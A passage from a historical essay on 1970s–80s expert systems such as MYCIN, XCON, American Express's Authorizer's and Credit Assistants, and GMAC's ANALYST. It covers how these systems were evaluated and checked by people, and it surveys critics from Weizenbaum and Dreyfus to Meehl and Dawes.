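
The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN therefore did about as well as specialists on these cases, and better than doctors with less training. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better. The doctors who treated the patients matched MYCIN on the number of cases that most judges approved, but they tended to do so by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

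The judges often disagreed with each other, so the highest score was only 65 per cent. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the judges. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. The ratings measured agreement with experts, which is related to whether the treatment would have worked but isn't the same. The highest-rated specialist missed one treatable infection, while the lowest-rated specialist missed none.

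Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number. Victor Yu had also written many of the meningitis rules, though the blinding and the outside judges reduced the risk that this would favour the program. A more important limit is that MYCIN started from a written summary, so a person had already examined the patient and recorded the findings.

To test how much the certainty factors mattered, William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the factors in all the rules to coarser scales and reran the same ten cases. With factors in steps of 0.2, MYCIN produced a different list of likely organisms in three cases but recommended the same drugs in all ten. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. The MYCIN team thought the recommendations were stable because one drug often works against many organisms. MYCIN's good results are therefore evidence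 for its rules but only weak evidence for its arithmetic, which might do worse in a field where the program has to pick one best answer. The team acknowledged this limitation in response to Adams's (1976) formal analysis in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*.

MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as working in a research setting and wanted more evidence of its reliability and effectiveness before doctors used it routinely. The 1979 study by Yu and colleagues supplied some evidence of reliability, but they still did not know whether practising doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible.

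The way the program worked probably counted against it too. According to *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, the doctor had to type an answer to each question and press the return key, which takes time on a busy ward. A hospital would also have needed specialists to keep the rules up to date. Yu and colleagues attributed part of the program's success to frequent additions, including one treatment so new that it had appeared only in recent journals.

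### Scorecards and the people in the middle

A scorecard is a much simpler way to reach a decision. Lenders usually derive its points from the records of earlier borrowers, giving more points to facts that were more common among those who repaid. Nobody has to explain why a fact matters. The applicant and the points in this example are invented.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Six years with the same employer | 40 |
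| Debt payments take 20 per cent of her income | 35 |
| Eight years with the same bank | 25 |
| Rents her home | 15 |
| One missed payment in the past two years | 10 |
| Total | 125 |

Suppose the lender accepts applicants with 140 points or more, declines those below 110 and refers everyone in between to an officer. This applicant has 125 points, so an officer reviews her case. The next table, also invented, shows how scores might be spread among 1,000 applicants. The lender can change the number of reviews by moving the two cut-offs, without changing the points for any fact.

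| Decline below | Accept from | Declined | Referred to an officer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 140 | 250 | 430 | 320 |
| 120 | 130 | 370 | 150 | 480 |
| 110 | 120 | 250 | 120 | 630 |

At six minutes a case, the 430 reviews in the top row take 43 hours and the 150 in the middle row take 15. The applicant with 125 points sees an officer under both of these policies, but under the policy in the bottom row she gets her loan without a review. A manager can save officers' time by changing two numbers, but each change also alters who gets credit.

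Some systems combined an expert's rules with a score. Kingston's *X-MATE* described a 1991 program for a large British building society, a lender that specialises in mortgages. Too many of its borrowers were defaulting, and branch managers had wide discretion over whom to accept. The developers interviewed experienced staff at head office and wrote rules that added risk points to an application. One rule flagged a high risk if the applicant was about to become self-employed and expected a large increase in income. The program first applied rules that needed only the application form. It went on to a credit search, and then to document checks, only if the total risk was high enough. The building society could easily change the thresholds for referring and rejecting applications.

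In tests on past loans, X-MATE picked out some that had ended in repossession and did not advise rejecting any that borrowers were still repaying. The building society had granted all of these loans, so the tests could not show how the program would treat applicants whom branch managers had turned away. Kingston reported that the program was complete but not yet in use, because the building society was reorganising.

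A rule can also take account of a combination of facts. The insurance company's underwriters had a medical guide that assigned points to each condition, based on the company's own studies of risk. But they rejected an applicant who was unemployed and had a history of mental problems, even though neither fact scored highly by itself. A scorecard that only adds points misses this combination unless someone includes it as a separate item.

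### Slow extraction and unforeseen cases

Since their work on DENDRAL, the MYCIN researchers had described putting expert knowledge into a program as a bottleneck, and the field came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The work could be slow. In the insurance study, after six months of meetings and more time programming, the researchers had a working program for only one of the underwriter's two decisions, what information to request. They planned next to have it classify a single type of applicant, or applicants with one particular disease.

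Clifford and colleagues pointed out that knowledge in a business is usually spread among several people, manuals and existing computer programs, which may contradict each other. An expert may also be in an awkward position if his own practice differs from the company's stated policy. Designers generally agreed that they could not yet build a system if they had to settle disagreements between experts, so they relied on one expert. This made the work manageable, but other underwriters might not accept the result.

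The rules were also less independent than they looked. The MYCIN team had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without studying the existing ones, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor without a comparison. Yu at first adjusted the factors in his meningitis rules until they worked with MYCIN's formula and its 0.2 cut-off, and then settled on a fixed scale. In 1976 his colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the other rules perform worse. Clifford and colleagues also had to restructure parts of their insurance program's code to add some new knowledge.

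The Stanford researchers built a program called TEIRESIAS to help experts find and correct faulty rules themselves. The researchers considered the experiment a success, but the specialists who worked with them never used the complete program routinely.

The other weakness is that a program could fail on cases just outside those its developers foresaw. The insurance researchers tested their program on eight applications, which their expert chose to represent a broad range, and found that it performed about as well as he did. He had also supplied the rules, and his judgement was the standard for the answers. Clifford and colleagues said that a program in real use would need far more cases and other underwriters, and asked how it would respond when someone without expertise gave it a case beyond its scope. The expert also did not know how the cases he had approved turned out, because the company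 did not tell its underwriters. A program that copied his decisions perfectly would therefore have copied any mistakes he had been unable to discover.

An applicant might be 35, healthy and a careful driver, and mention in a letter that she is about to sail around the world alone. An underwriter who read the letter would stop and think. But if the form has no box for such a plan and no rule mentions it, the program treats her as an ordinary healthy applicant. It produces no error message, because every rule that applies has worked correctly, and it doesn't refer her to a person, because her application looks routine.

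Unforeseen combinations of familiar facts can cause the same trouble. In an argument with Yu about his small certainty factors, Clancey warned that several rules might each add a little support for a diagnosis when the facts made no sense together. A doctor would object, "Hey, wait a minute, these 6 clauses can't appear together", and ask why the patient had received a certain drug at all, but MYCIN would just add up the evidence. Clancey acknowledged Yu's view that combining the facts would have required far more rules. Yu replied that he had separated the facts because he believed they were independent.

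Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem with programs that reason from basic principles. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described Sophie, a program that could work out how a physical device should behave. If the device's actual output differed, Sophie used the same principles to suggest which part might be broken, so its developers did not have to list every fault in advance. This approach requires a good account of how something works. Engineers have that for many devices, but underwriters do not have it for an applicant's future.

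## What did the first working systems decide, and who checked them?

MYCIN never entered routine use, but by the end of the 1980s several companies relied on expert systems daily. The best-documented ones configured computers, assessed card charges, and reviewed accounts and loans. The people who built these systems wrote most of the surviving accounts of them, so those accounts are more reliable about how the systems worked than about how much they achieved.

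### XCON and Digital's computers

XCON decided how to put together the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold. Digital let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of its systems were one of a kind. A VAX-11 computer typically had about 90 components. Someone had to check that the order included everything the machine needed, then work out where each part went and how to connect it to the others. Digital had failed three times to write a conventional program for this. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built XCON out of rules, under the name R1, and told its history in *The Formative Years* (1981).

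R1 started with the customer's order and a database of 420 parts, with eight to ten facts about each. It went through about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible next steps at each. It then produced a corrected order and a set of diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

In April 1979 a first version of R1, with 250 rules, could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He promised to deliver a program by the end of September that would configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly and be easy to fix when it failed. By then it had about 750 rules. He was surprised that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

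Digital then tested R1 on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, or 58 hours in all. They found 12 mistakes. Ten concerned details so fine that the people who normally configured systems did not work them out at all. The developers corrected the mistakes after each batch of ten orders, so the program improved during the test. If each mistake was in a different order, R1 got 76 per cent of the orders right, just above the target. The experts were very impressed and recommended putting it into use.

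From January 1980, one of Digital's plants used R1 to configure VAX-11/780 computers. The technical editor who had previously done this work became R1's "supervisor", checking its diagrams and passing the correct ones to the technicians.

As more plants began to use R1, Digital introduced a form for reporting configurations that looked wrong. Between May and December 1980 the supervisors filled one in for about 40 per cent of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five classes of roughly equal size: a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the order as entered, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. Each class then went to particular people to resolve.

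These results disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon after the test. But R1 had probably not become worse. Only three of the five classes of problem were faults in the program or its database, and three-fifths of 40 per cent is 24 per cent of orders, the same proportion as the test's 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The match is rough, since a report could cover several problems and orders had become more complicated. Still, the test had been a fair warning, though it was easy to discount because the mistakes were small and simple to fix. McDermott attributed the continuing errors to inexperience, since R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

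One plant complained about how R1 handled incomplete orders. About a fifth of orders arrived with parts missing, and R1 added them, as its developers had intended. But the plant normally assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares, so R1 was making a decision that belonged to the customer. An expert checking R1's diagrams would have found nothing wrong, because the completed machines were technically sound. The developers changed R1 to configure these orders twice, once with the missing parts added and once without the parts that depended on them.

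Bobrow and colleagues, who reviewed the project in 1986, wrote that Digital had almost cancelled it three times. They blamed the term "expert system", which led people to expect an instant expert while the prototype was still making mistakes. McDermott, by contrast, recalled that R1 made no enemies because it seldom did less than people expected. Both saw high expectations as a danger, and McDermott credited the project's spokesmen with working hard to keep them low.

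By 1986 the program, now called XCON, had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work. Bobrow and colleagues reported that it configured over 97 per cent of Digital's orders for VAX-11 systems. Writers often credit XCON with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. That may be right, but the 97 per cent figure isn't evidence for it, because it measures how many orders XCON handled and not how many it configured correctly.

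They also reported that XCON had made configurations quicker and more accurate. Both mattered financially, because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a missing part could delay that. XCON also configured most orders in a more consistent style than the technical editors had, with the unexpected benefit that Digital could tune its factory to a more standard product. The editors got through more work and were happier, since they could concentrate on the interesting problems.

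Some of the work moved to maintaining the system and its data. The group that Digital set up in 1980 to look after R1 had twelve people, including five to maintain the program and three to collect data about parts. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or around twelve every working day. Digital told outsiders that the savings far exceeded these costs, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months.

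At the end of his history, McDermott wrote that he had repeatedly told Digital that R1 would need a long apprenticeship and would make occasional mistakes even afterwards. He thought his colleagues had accepted the need for an apprenticeship but not that R1 "will always make mistakes". He wondered whether any large company would be ready to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

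### The Authorizer's Assistant

At American Express the decision was whether to accept a charge while the cardholder waited in the shop. An older automated system on the company's main computer already handled the easy cases, which were most of the charges. It referred the rest to employees called authorizers, typically because the cardholder had not paid for earlier purchases or because the size or frequency of the charges suggested fraud. The Authorizer's Assistant, which went into full use in 1988 or 1989 (sources differ), dealt only with these referred charges.

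Kingston (1989) described what the authorizer saw in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The program looked up the cardholder's past transactions and other facts, and could suggest polite questions to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then assessed the cardholder's creditworthiness and recommended accepting or declining the charge, but the authorizer made the final decision. A further screen listed the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justified each one, which gave the authorizer some grounds for disagreeing.

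In validation tests, the program handled 96.5 per cent of transactions correctly, compared with an average of 85 per cent for human authorizers. But Kingston did not explain who decided which answers were correct. If a correct answer was one that followed company policy, the program had an advantage because it was built from that policy, and the test mainly measured consistency. If senior authorizers supplied the answers, the test measured agreement with them. American Express could also have checked whether cardholders eventually paid, which is closer to what it cared about, but only for the charges it accepted. Kingston's sources included an employee of Inference Corporation, which sold the software tool used to build the program, so the figure may have come from a company with an interest in the result.

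A single percentage can also hide what kind of errors a program makes. Suppose that 1,000 referred charges include 35 that the cardholders will never pay. A program that accepted every charge would be right 96.5 per cent of the time without catching any of the bad ones. The Authorizer's Assistant presumably did better, but the published figure is not enough to confirm it. Separate figures for bad charges accepted and good charges declined would have been more useful, because the first mistake loses money and the second embarrasses a customer.

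Kingston was more specific about the program's weaknesses, which were mostly in common sense. The program could not draw conclusions, as an authorizer could, from the name of the shop or restaurant where the cardholder was. It also could not allow for an explanation such as "It's winter, and my wife has had a baby prematurely." An authorizer who heard this on the telephone would understand the sudden spending at once and could overrule the program's recommendation.

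That safeguard became weaker when the program began to settle charges by itself. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) reports that the program resolved some of the referred charges automatically and sent the others to an authorizer with its advice. The father of the premature baby could explain himself only if the program passed his case on, and it could not detect that he had something to explain. Neither Kingston nor Dzierzanowski and colleagues described how American Express found the program's mistakes once it was in use.

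The program was still called an "assistant". In *AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's column from about the end of 1992, the trade journalist Harvey Newquist wrote that it "does the work of 700 authorizers" and that estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. He gave no source for either claim. The first could be true without 700 people losing their jobs. The program might have let 700 authorizers work twice as fast, with a person still deciding every case. American Express might also have avoided hiring people as its business grew. But Newquist described the program as a replacement for labour, even though it was named as an aid to the person doing the job.

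### The Credit Assistant

American Express built a second system, the Credit Assistant, to help decide what to do about risky accounts. Statistical models picked out accounts that showed signs of trouble, such as late payments, and put them in a queue for credit analysts. An account could stay under review for weeks while different analysts looked at it a dozen times or more. Each time, the analyst had to choose what to do next, from checking again in a few weeks to cancelling the card.

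The Credit Assistant drew on the cardholder's income, occupation, bank details, payments and purchases, along with a credit bureau report and notes of earlier contacts. It picked out the relevant information and recommended an action. Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 transactions on the company's computer to resolve a case, but now a single transaction brought up both the information and the advice. The program also applied the law of the cardholder's state, since a debt collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

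Analysts made the final decision on the cases they saw. But Dzierzanowski and colleagues, two of whom worked for American Express and one for Inference, wrote that planned improvements would let the system decide some cases, write to cardholders and order more information by itself. The developers had a test bed for measuring how the rules affected credit operations. Their account has no error rate for the program or for analysts before it was introduced. Dr. Dobb's reported the company's estimate that the system raised productivity by 20 per cent and saved at least $1.4 million a year.

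The Credit Assistant also used the Authorizer's Assistant's assessment of an account. An analyst who saw unfavourable assessments of a cardholder from both programs might treat them as independent, though one had contributed to the other.

### ANALYST and the car dealers

ANALYST dealt with larger and slower decisions. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), the car maker's finance company, lent dealers money to stock vehicles, and the dealers repaid the loans as they sold the vehicles. At least once a year, a GMAC credit analyst reviewed each dealer's finances, recommended how much to lend and suggested ways to reduce the risk. Managers then accepted or changed the recommendations. Michael Hutson of GMAC described the system in a 1989 conference paper, *ANALYST*.

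By his account, GMAC was short of experience as well as time. Managers had retired and the business had grown, so GMAC had promoted many people from the ranks. The new analysts seldom had training in accounting or finance. They followed procedures well enough but often missed signs that a dealer was in trouble. Some were too lenient because they feared losing business to competitors, and others were so strict that they drove good dealers away.

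ANALYST's main input was a four-page financial statement from the dealer, and a review used more than a thousand items of data. These statements contained many errors, and a small percentage of dealers deliberately misrepresented their finances. A separate set of rules therefore checked for missing, inconsistent or doubtful figures before the review began, and the human analyst decided whether to accept the data and continue. These rules also determined how closely the program questioned the analyst about the dealer.

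Hutson gave the example of a dealer with enough used cars to last 73 days. ANALYST classified this as an overstock, and further rules classed the dealer as having too much money tied up in used cars. The standard remedy was to sell the stock, but after more analysis ANALYST might narrow this to the cars that had been there for over 30 days. An analyst could stop at any question to ask why it mattered, what accounting theory lay behind it or how a particular ratio worked. GMAC's staff had written most of these explanations in advance, because they found the ones that came with the software inadequate for ordinary users.

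In 1988 GMAC installed ANALYST in all 230 of its American branches, for 400 analysts who carried out nearly 20,000 reviews a year. Each review had taken six to seven hours, or about 130,000 hours a year in total. Hutson estimated that the system would save 55,000 of those hours, or 42 per cent, somewhat less than the 50 per cent GMAC had hoped for. Analysts had completed 12,000 reviews by the time he wrote, and most of those who answered a survey reported saving time. Nobody could yet say whether the recommendations were any better, since dealers who borrow too much may take years to default.

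Of these systems, ANALYST had the firmest human control, because an analyst could question the data and managers could question the analyst. But GMAC expected to save money by putting less effort into internal compliance audits and cancelling a planned training course. The audits and the course would both have helped people find mistakes that the program missed. However, GMAC also expected ANALYST itself to train the analysts, and its explanations could have done some of that.

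### What British companies were doing

Such well-known systems were unusual. A survey by the British consultants D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins in *Expert systems in UK business* gives a better idea of what companies were running in the mid to late 1980s. It updated a 1984 report for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a government computing research programme.

They approached fifteen organisations that seemed likely to have interesting experience, including British Gas, Shell and five suppliers of computer services, and did not try to find a representative sample. They left out all the banks, which they thought were not ready to talk. Even in this favourable group, the most experienced companies had only 8 to 12 systems in operation, and slightly more companies had two to five. Some well-known organisations had not yet put any into use.

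Secrecy distorted the results in the other direction. Companies said less about a project the closer it came to giving them a commercial advantage, so D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins heard mostly about the simplest ones. Some companies may have had more ambitious systems that they wouldn't discuss, though secrecy also makes it easy to exaggerate.

The projects that companies described were modest. British Telecom wrote 270 rules for finding faults in office telephones. With these rules, apprentices and a non-expert engineer could repair the phones with less supervision. At British Gas, a program predicted how long the pipes in a new gas well would resist corrosion. It cut the job from half a day to a few minutes and assumed the worst case whenever a figure was missing. British Gas let only the corrosion expert use the program, not the engineers who designed the wells, because he understood its limits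 and could add his own judgement before passing on the answer.

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins took a similar view of rules that came from data instead of from an expert. Some software could produce rules by induction, which means working back from past cases to rules that would give the same answers. They insisted that such rules "should always be subject to human checking", because the program did not understand what it had "learnt". For example, if all the bad loans in a set of examples happened to come from one town, the software might produce a rule against lending there, and the rule would fit every example. A loan officer who read it could see that the town was probably a coincidence, or that the real cause was the closure of its main employer.

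D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found much less checking of complete systems. Companies seldom audited a system before distributing it widely, although some systems in the oil industry had gone to more than a hundred sites. They could not establish how companies normally decided a system was fit for use, and presumed it was often a matter of opinion. Part of a program might contain only one expert's account of what he did, if other specialists found it plausible.

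### How the factory comparison affected the systems

Companies mostly chose narrow, frequent tasks, as a manufacturer would, but this is weak evidence that the comparison with factories influenced them, because the technology could do little else. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that took an expert an hour or two. Simpler software could probably handle shorter tasks, and longer ones usually needed too much knowledge. They also warned against tasks that depended on common sense or on understanding people's intentions. American Express had already learned to keep tasks narrow from K:Base, a 1984 project to get the best value from international money transfers, which it abandoned partly because the scope was too broad.

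High volume mattered commercially because it let GMAC spread the cost of ANALYST over 20,000 reviews a year. Frequent decisions also supplied plenty of test cases. But a frequent decision isn't always worth automating. Bobrow and colleagues described a prototype at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit, which took up between 30 and 50 per cent of a repair group's resources. While the project was on hold for three months, Xerox replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily changed circuit board, which left too little difficult diagnosis to justify an expert system.

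The comparison more clearly influenced how companies measured success. The table below lists the evidence given in the accounts of the four main systems.

| System | Speed and labour | Consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCON | Less time for each order | More uniform configurations | 12 mistakes in 50 test orders; problem reports on about 40% of orders in 1980 |
| Authorizer's Assistant | Faster than people; later "the work of 700 authorizers" | None given | 96.5% in tests, by an unstated standard |
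| Credit Assistant | 22 transactions cut to one; productivity up 20% | The same credit policies for every case | None given |
| ANALYST | An estimated 55,000 hours saved a year | Standard reviews for all dealers | None given |

A factory manager would count speed, uniformity and labour, which are much easier to measure than good judgement. A company can time a review on the day it happens, but it may wait years to learn whether a loan was wise. Managers may therefore have cared whether decisions were correct, even though there is little evidence about whether they were. Without that evidence, a system could look successful while making worse decisions than the people before it. Of the four systems, only XCON has a published record of errors found in use. Its decisions were also easier to check, since a computer configured with a missing cable will not work.

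The factory comparison also made human review look like a cost to reduce. Dzierzanowski and colleagues listed "referral reduction" among the broad uses of expert systems at American Express, meaning that programs would settle cases that had previously gone to people. Suppose the main computer referred 10,000 charges a week and the Authorizer's Assistant settled 7,000 of them alone. At the 3.5 per cent error rate from its tests, it would get 245 wrong without an authorizer seeing them. The number might be lower if the program settled only the clearest cases, but someone would have to check a sample to find out.

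Companies could have used the same technology differently. Xerox's Pride system helped engineers design the paper-handling parts of copiers, and its developers described it as a designer's assistant because they expected it would always lack some knowledge. When Pride ran out of acceptable options, it prompted the engineer for guidance. It could also check engineers' work, and in one test it found flaws in a design and proposed one that avoided them. Pride was still in testing in 1986, so it shows that companies had an alternative, but not that the alternative would have been as profitable.

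The Credit Assistant is the clearest example of how the volume of work could determine the amount of review. Its control panel let a manager adjust the program to suit daily operations. If more cases than expected came in, the manager could give the program more authority to resolve them without a person. Fewer people would then look at its decisions, even though the decisions would be no more reliable than on other days. Correcting a faulty rule took longer than adjusting these settings, because rule changes had to wait for the next scheduled update of the company's mainframe software.

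## Can judgement be written down as rules?

The companies that installed XCON and the Credit Assistant assumed that developers could write down enough of a specialist's judgement as rules for the systems to work. Several critics denied this, and Joseph Weizenbaum objected to handing some decisions to computers whether or not the rules worked. These objections rest on different premises, though people often treat them as one, and evidence that defeats one may not affect another.

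### Decisions a computer should not make

Weizenbaum made his moral case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to develop MYCIN, described it as a book about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do (*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, 1976).

The argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which the Social Science Research Council explains in its summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is calculation and can in principle be programmed, while choosing depends on judgement, which also takes account of emotions and other things outside mathematics. Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible, but argued that we should never let computers make important decisions, because these need compassion and wisdom, which computers will always lack.

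Weizenbaum's claim about compassion can mean two things. It may mean that a judge without compassion will pass worse sentences. Researchers could test this claim about ability if people agreed on what makes a sentence good. Or it may mean that society owes a defendant a decision by someone who understands what prison is like, even if a program would have chosen the same sentence. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute the second claim, which seems to be the one Weizenbaum cared about most. He thought it was wrong even to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer.

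He also feared that people would turn moral questions into technical ones. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retell his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They suggested widespread use of landmines instead, rather than opposing the bombing on moral grounds.

It is harder to say which decisions the argument covers. Weizenbaum proposed rejecting any project that would disgust every civilised person, and any that would clearly have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, found this part of the argument weak. Weizenbaum's example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which millions of people now use on their phones. The same test would have ruled out the telephone. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a decision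 to punish someone or take away their child needs a person who can answer for it. That claim does not apply to reordering stock, and whether it applies to loans is debatable.

### Why rules might stop at competence

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that rules could make a program competent but not expert. They based this on an account of how adults learn a skill, which Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrated with driving and chess in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*.

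| Stage | How the learner decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise | Changes to second gear at 10 miles an hour |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses signs learned from examples | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what to pay attention to | Considers speed and road surface on an exit ramp, decides the car is going too fast, then decides how to slow down |
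| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet curve, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Lifts off the accelerator and brakes without deliberating |

Their argument against expert systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation from long experience of similar ones.
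2. Knowledge engineers can give a program only the rules that an expert is able to state.
3. A program with only those rules will perform like a person who still follows rules.
4. Expert systems will therefore become competent but not expert.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, drew support from Edward Feigenbaum's own experience. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree but add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The brothers compared him to Socrates, who asked a religious expert how to recognise a pious act and got only examples. Feigenbaum, however, believed that experts still use their rules but are no longer aware of them, just as we think hard about each step when we learn to tie our shoes and later do it without thinking.

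The brothers ran an experiment relevant to this disagreement. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, so he can't have relied much on conscious calculation. But Feigenbaum could accept this result, because he thought the rules had become unconscious.

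The third premise is the weakest, because a program can match an expert's results without working the way the expert does. The brothers wrote that programs had still not reached master level, and pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which used rules from master players and could beat any amateur but not a champion. They wrote this in about 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching millions of positions a second. MYCIN's results against the Stanford specialists also count against their argument, though they could reply that doctors had already examined the patients.

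Researchers on expertise dispute the stages too. The psychologist Fernand Gobet cited the model as an example of the serious mistakes researchers make when they ignore work in other fields. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that he had read the brothers selectively and mischaracterised them. A more modest version of the argument, which doesn't need the five stages, is that rules fail when a skill depends on perceiving something nobody can describe well, such as the sound of an engine or the manner of a drunk driver.

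### What designers leave out and users put in

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made a different argument in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed commands to move simulated blocks, and Flores had been a minister in Chile. They pointed out that a program can reason only about the objects and properties its designer chose in advance. A breakdown, their term for the failure of people's usual way of coping, is often caused by something the designer left out. They concluded that a program cannot detect a breakdown in its own framing of a problem, so a person has to.

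The insurance applicant who is about to sail around the world alone illustrates this argument well. An insurer could add a box to the form for "anything else", but a program built from rules couldn't use most of the answers. An underwriter who has used the same form for twenty years may stop looking beyond it too, but unlike the program, she can set the form aside if something seems odd, provided her employer gives her the time.

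Harry Collins, a British sociologist, argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that users constantly put situations into terms a machine can accept and correct what comes out, using everyday knowledge without noticing. For example, if a man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall converts his height to centimetres on a pocket calculator, it shows 175.26. He supplies part of the answer himself when he writes down 175, because he knows that nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre.

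If Collins is right, some of a program's success in a test with skilled users comes from their skill, and its results will get worse when less skilled people use it. A company can check this by giving the same cases to experienced and inexperienced users. O'Leary's experiment with students and consultants showed that users can enter the same case differently. Collins's argument mainly counts against removing the user and expecting the same results. It is compatible with such programs being useful, as calculators are.

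The anthropologist Diana Forsythe found that developers also left things out. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports her extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. They counted only some of what they did as "work", and they studied experts just as selectively. For example, if a knowledge engineer thinks that a doctor's work is reasoning about symptoms, he may not ask how she gets a frightened patient to mention them. Developers knew that their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", or fail abruptly outside their narrow area, and considered this a purely technical problem. Forsythe thought the developers' unstated assumptions were partly to blame.

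Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, objected that Forsythe had focused too narrowly on knowledge engineers. Any notation for recording knowledge commits its users to certain kinds of objects and ways of reasoning, which biases what they record, whatever they think about work. Both explanations may be true, but they suggest different remedies. A richer notation would help with the problem Roy described. To address the one Forsythe described, developers would do better to watch experts at work as well as interview them.

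### Simple formulas against experts

Psychologists had meanwhile tested expert judgement against formulas, and the results were awkward for all these critics. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of two ways to predict what will happen to a person: clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts in her head, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. He found about twenty comparisons, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in the journal *Science* that nearly a hundred studies had produced much the same result.

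In a typical study, researchers show experts facts about people whose outcomes are already on record and ask them to predict those outcomes. The researchers then compare the experts' accuracy with that of a formula that uses the same facts. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. The researchers checked these judgements against later diagnoses based on more information.

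*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gathered several such studies. The figures in the table are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions are no help and 1 means they match the outcomes perfectly.

| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Formula that imitates the judges | Formula with equal weights | Formula fitted to past outcomes, tested on new cases |
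|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged by 80 students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by 41 students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A formula with equal weights needs very little statistics. For each fact, it subtracts the average, divides by the typical spread, and then adds up the results. Suppose applicants average 650 on an entrance test, with a typical spread of 50, and have average grades of 3.5, with a spread of 0.25. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 scores 2 on the test and −0.8 on grades, for a total of 1.2. Another with 680 and 3.7 scores 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4, so she ranks higher.

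The exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Moderate rounding of MYCIN's certainty factors also did not change its drug recommendations.

The formulas that imitated the judges did better than the judges. One explanation was that the formulas captured an expert's policy and applied it consistently, while the expert's own judgements varied with irrelevant circumstances. This would have been good news for knowledge engineers. But Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against an applicant, so that higher test scores always helped. On average, these formulas did about as well as the imitations, so the judges had contributed little beyond knowing which facts counted for or against.

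A study of bank lending came closest to favouring the experts. Forty-three loan officers tried to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios they had requested. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for formulas that imitated them. But predictions based on the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80 per cent of the time, and only nine of the officers did better.

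The admissions committee's figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, and even the best formulas left most of the differences between people unexplained. One dean dismissed a formula that had a correlation of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for his committee's judgement, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the differences the formula missed.

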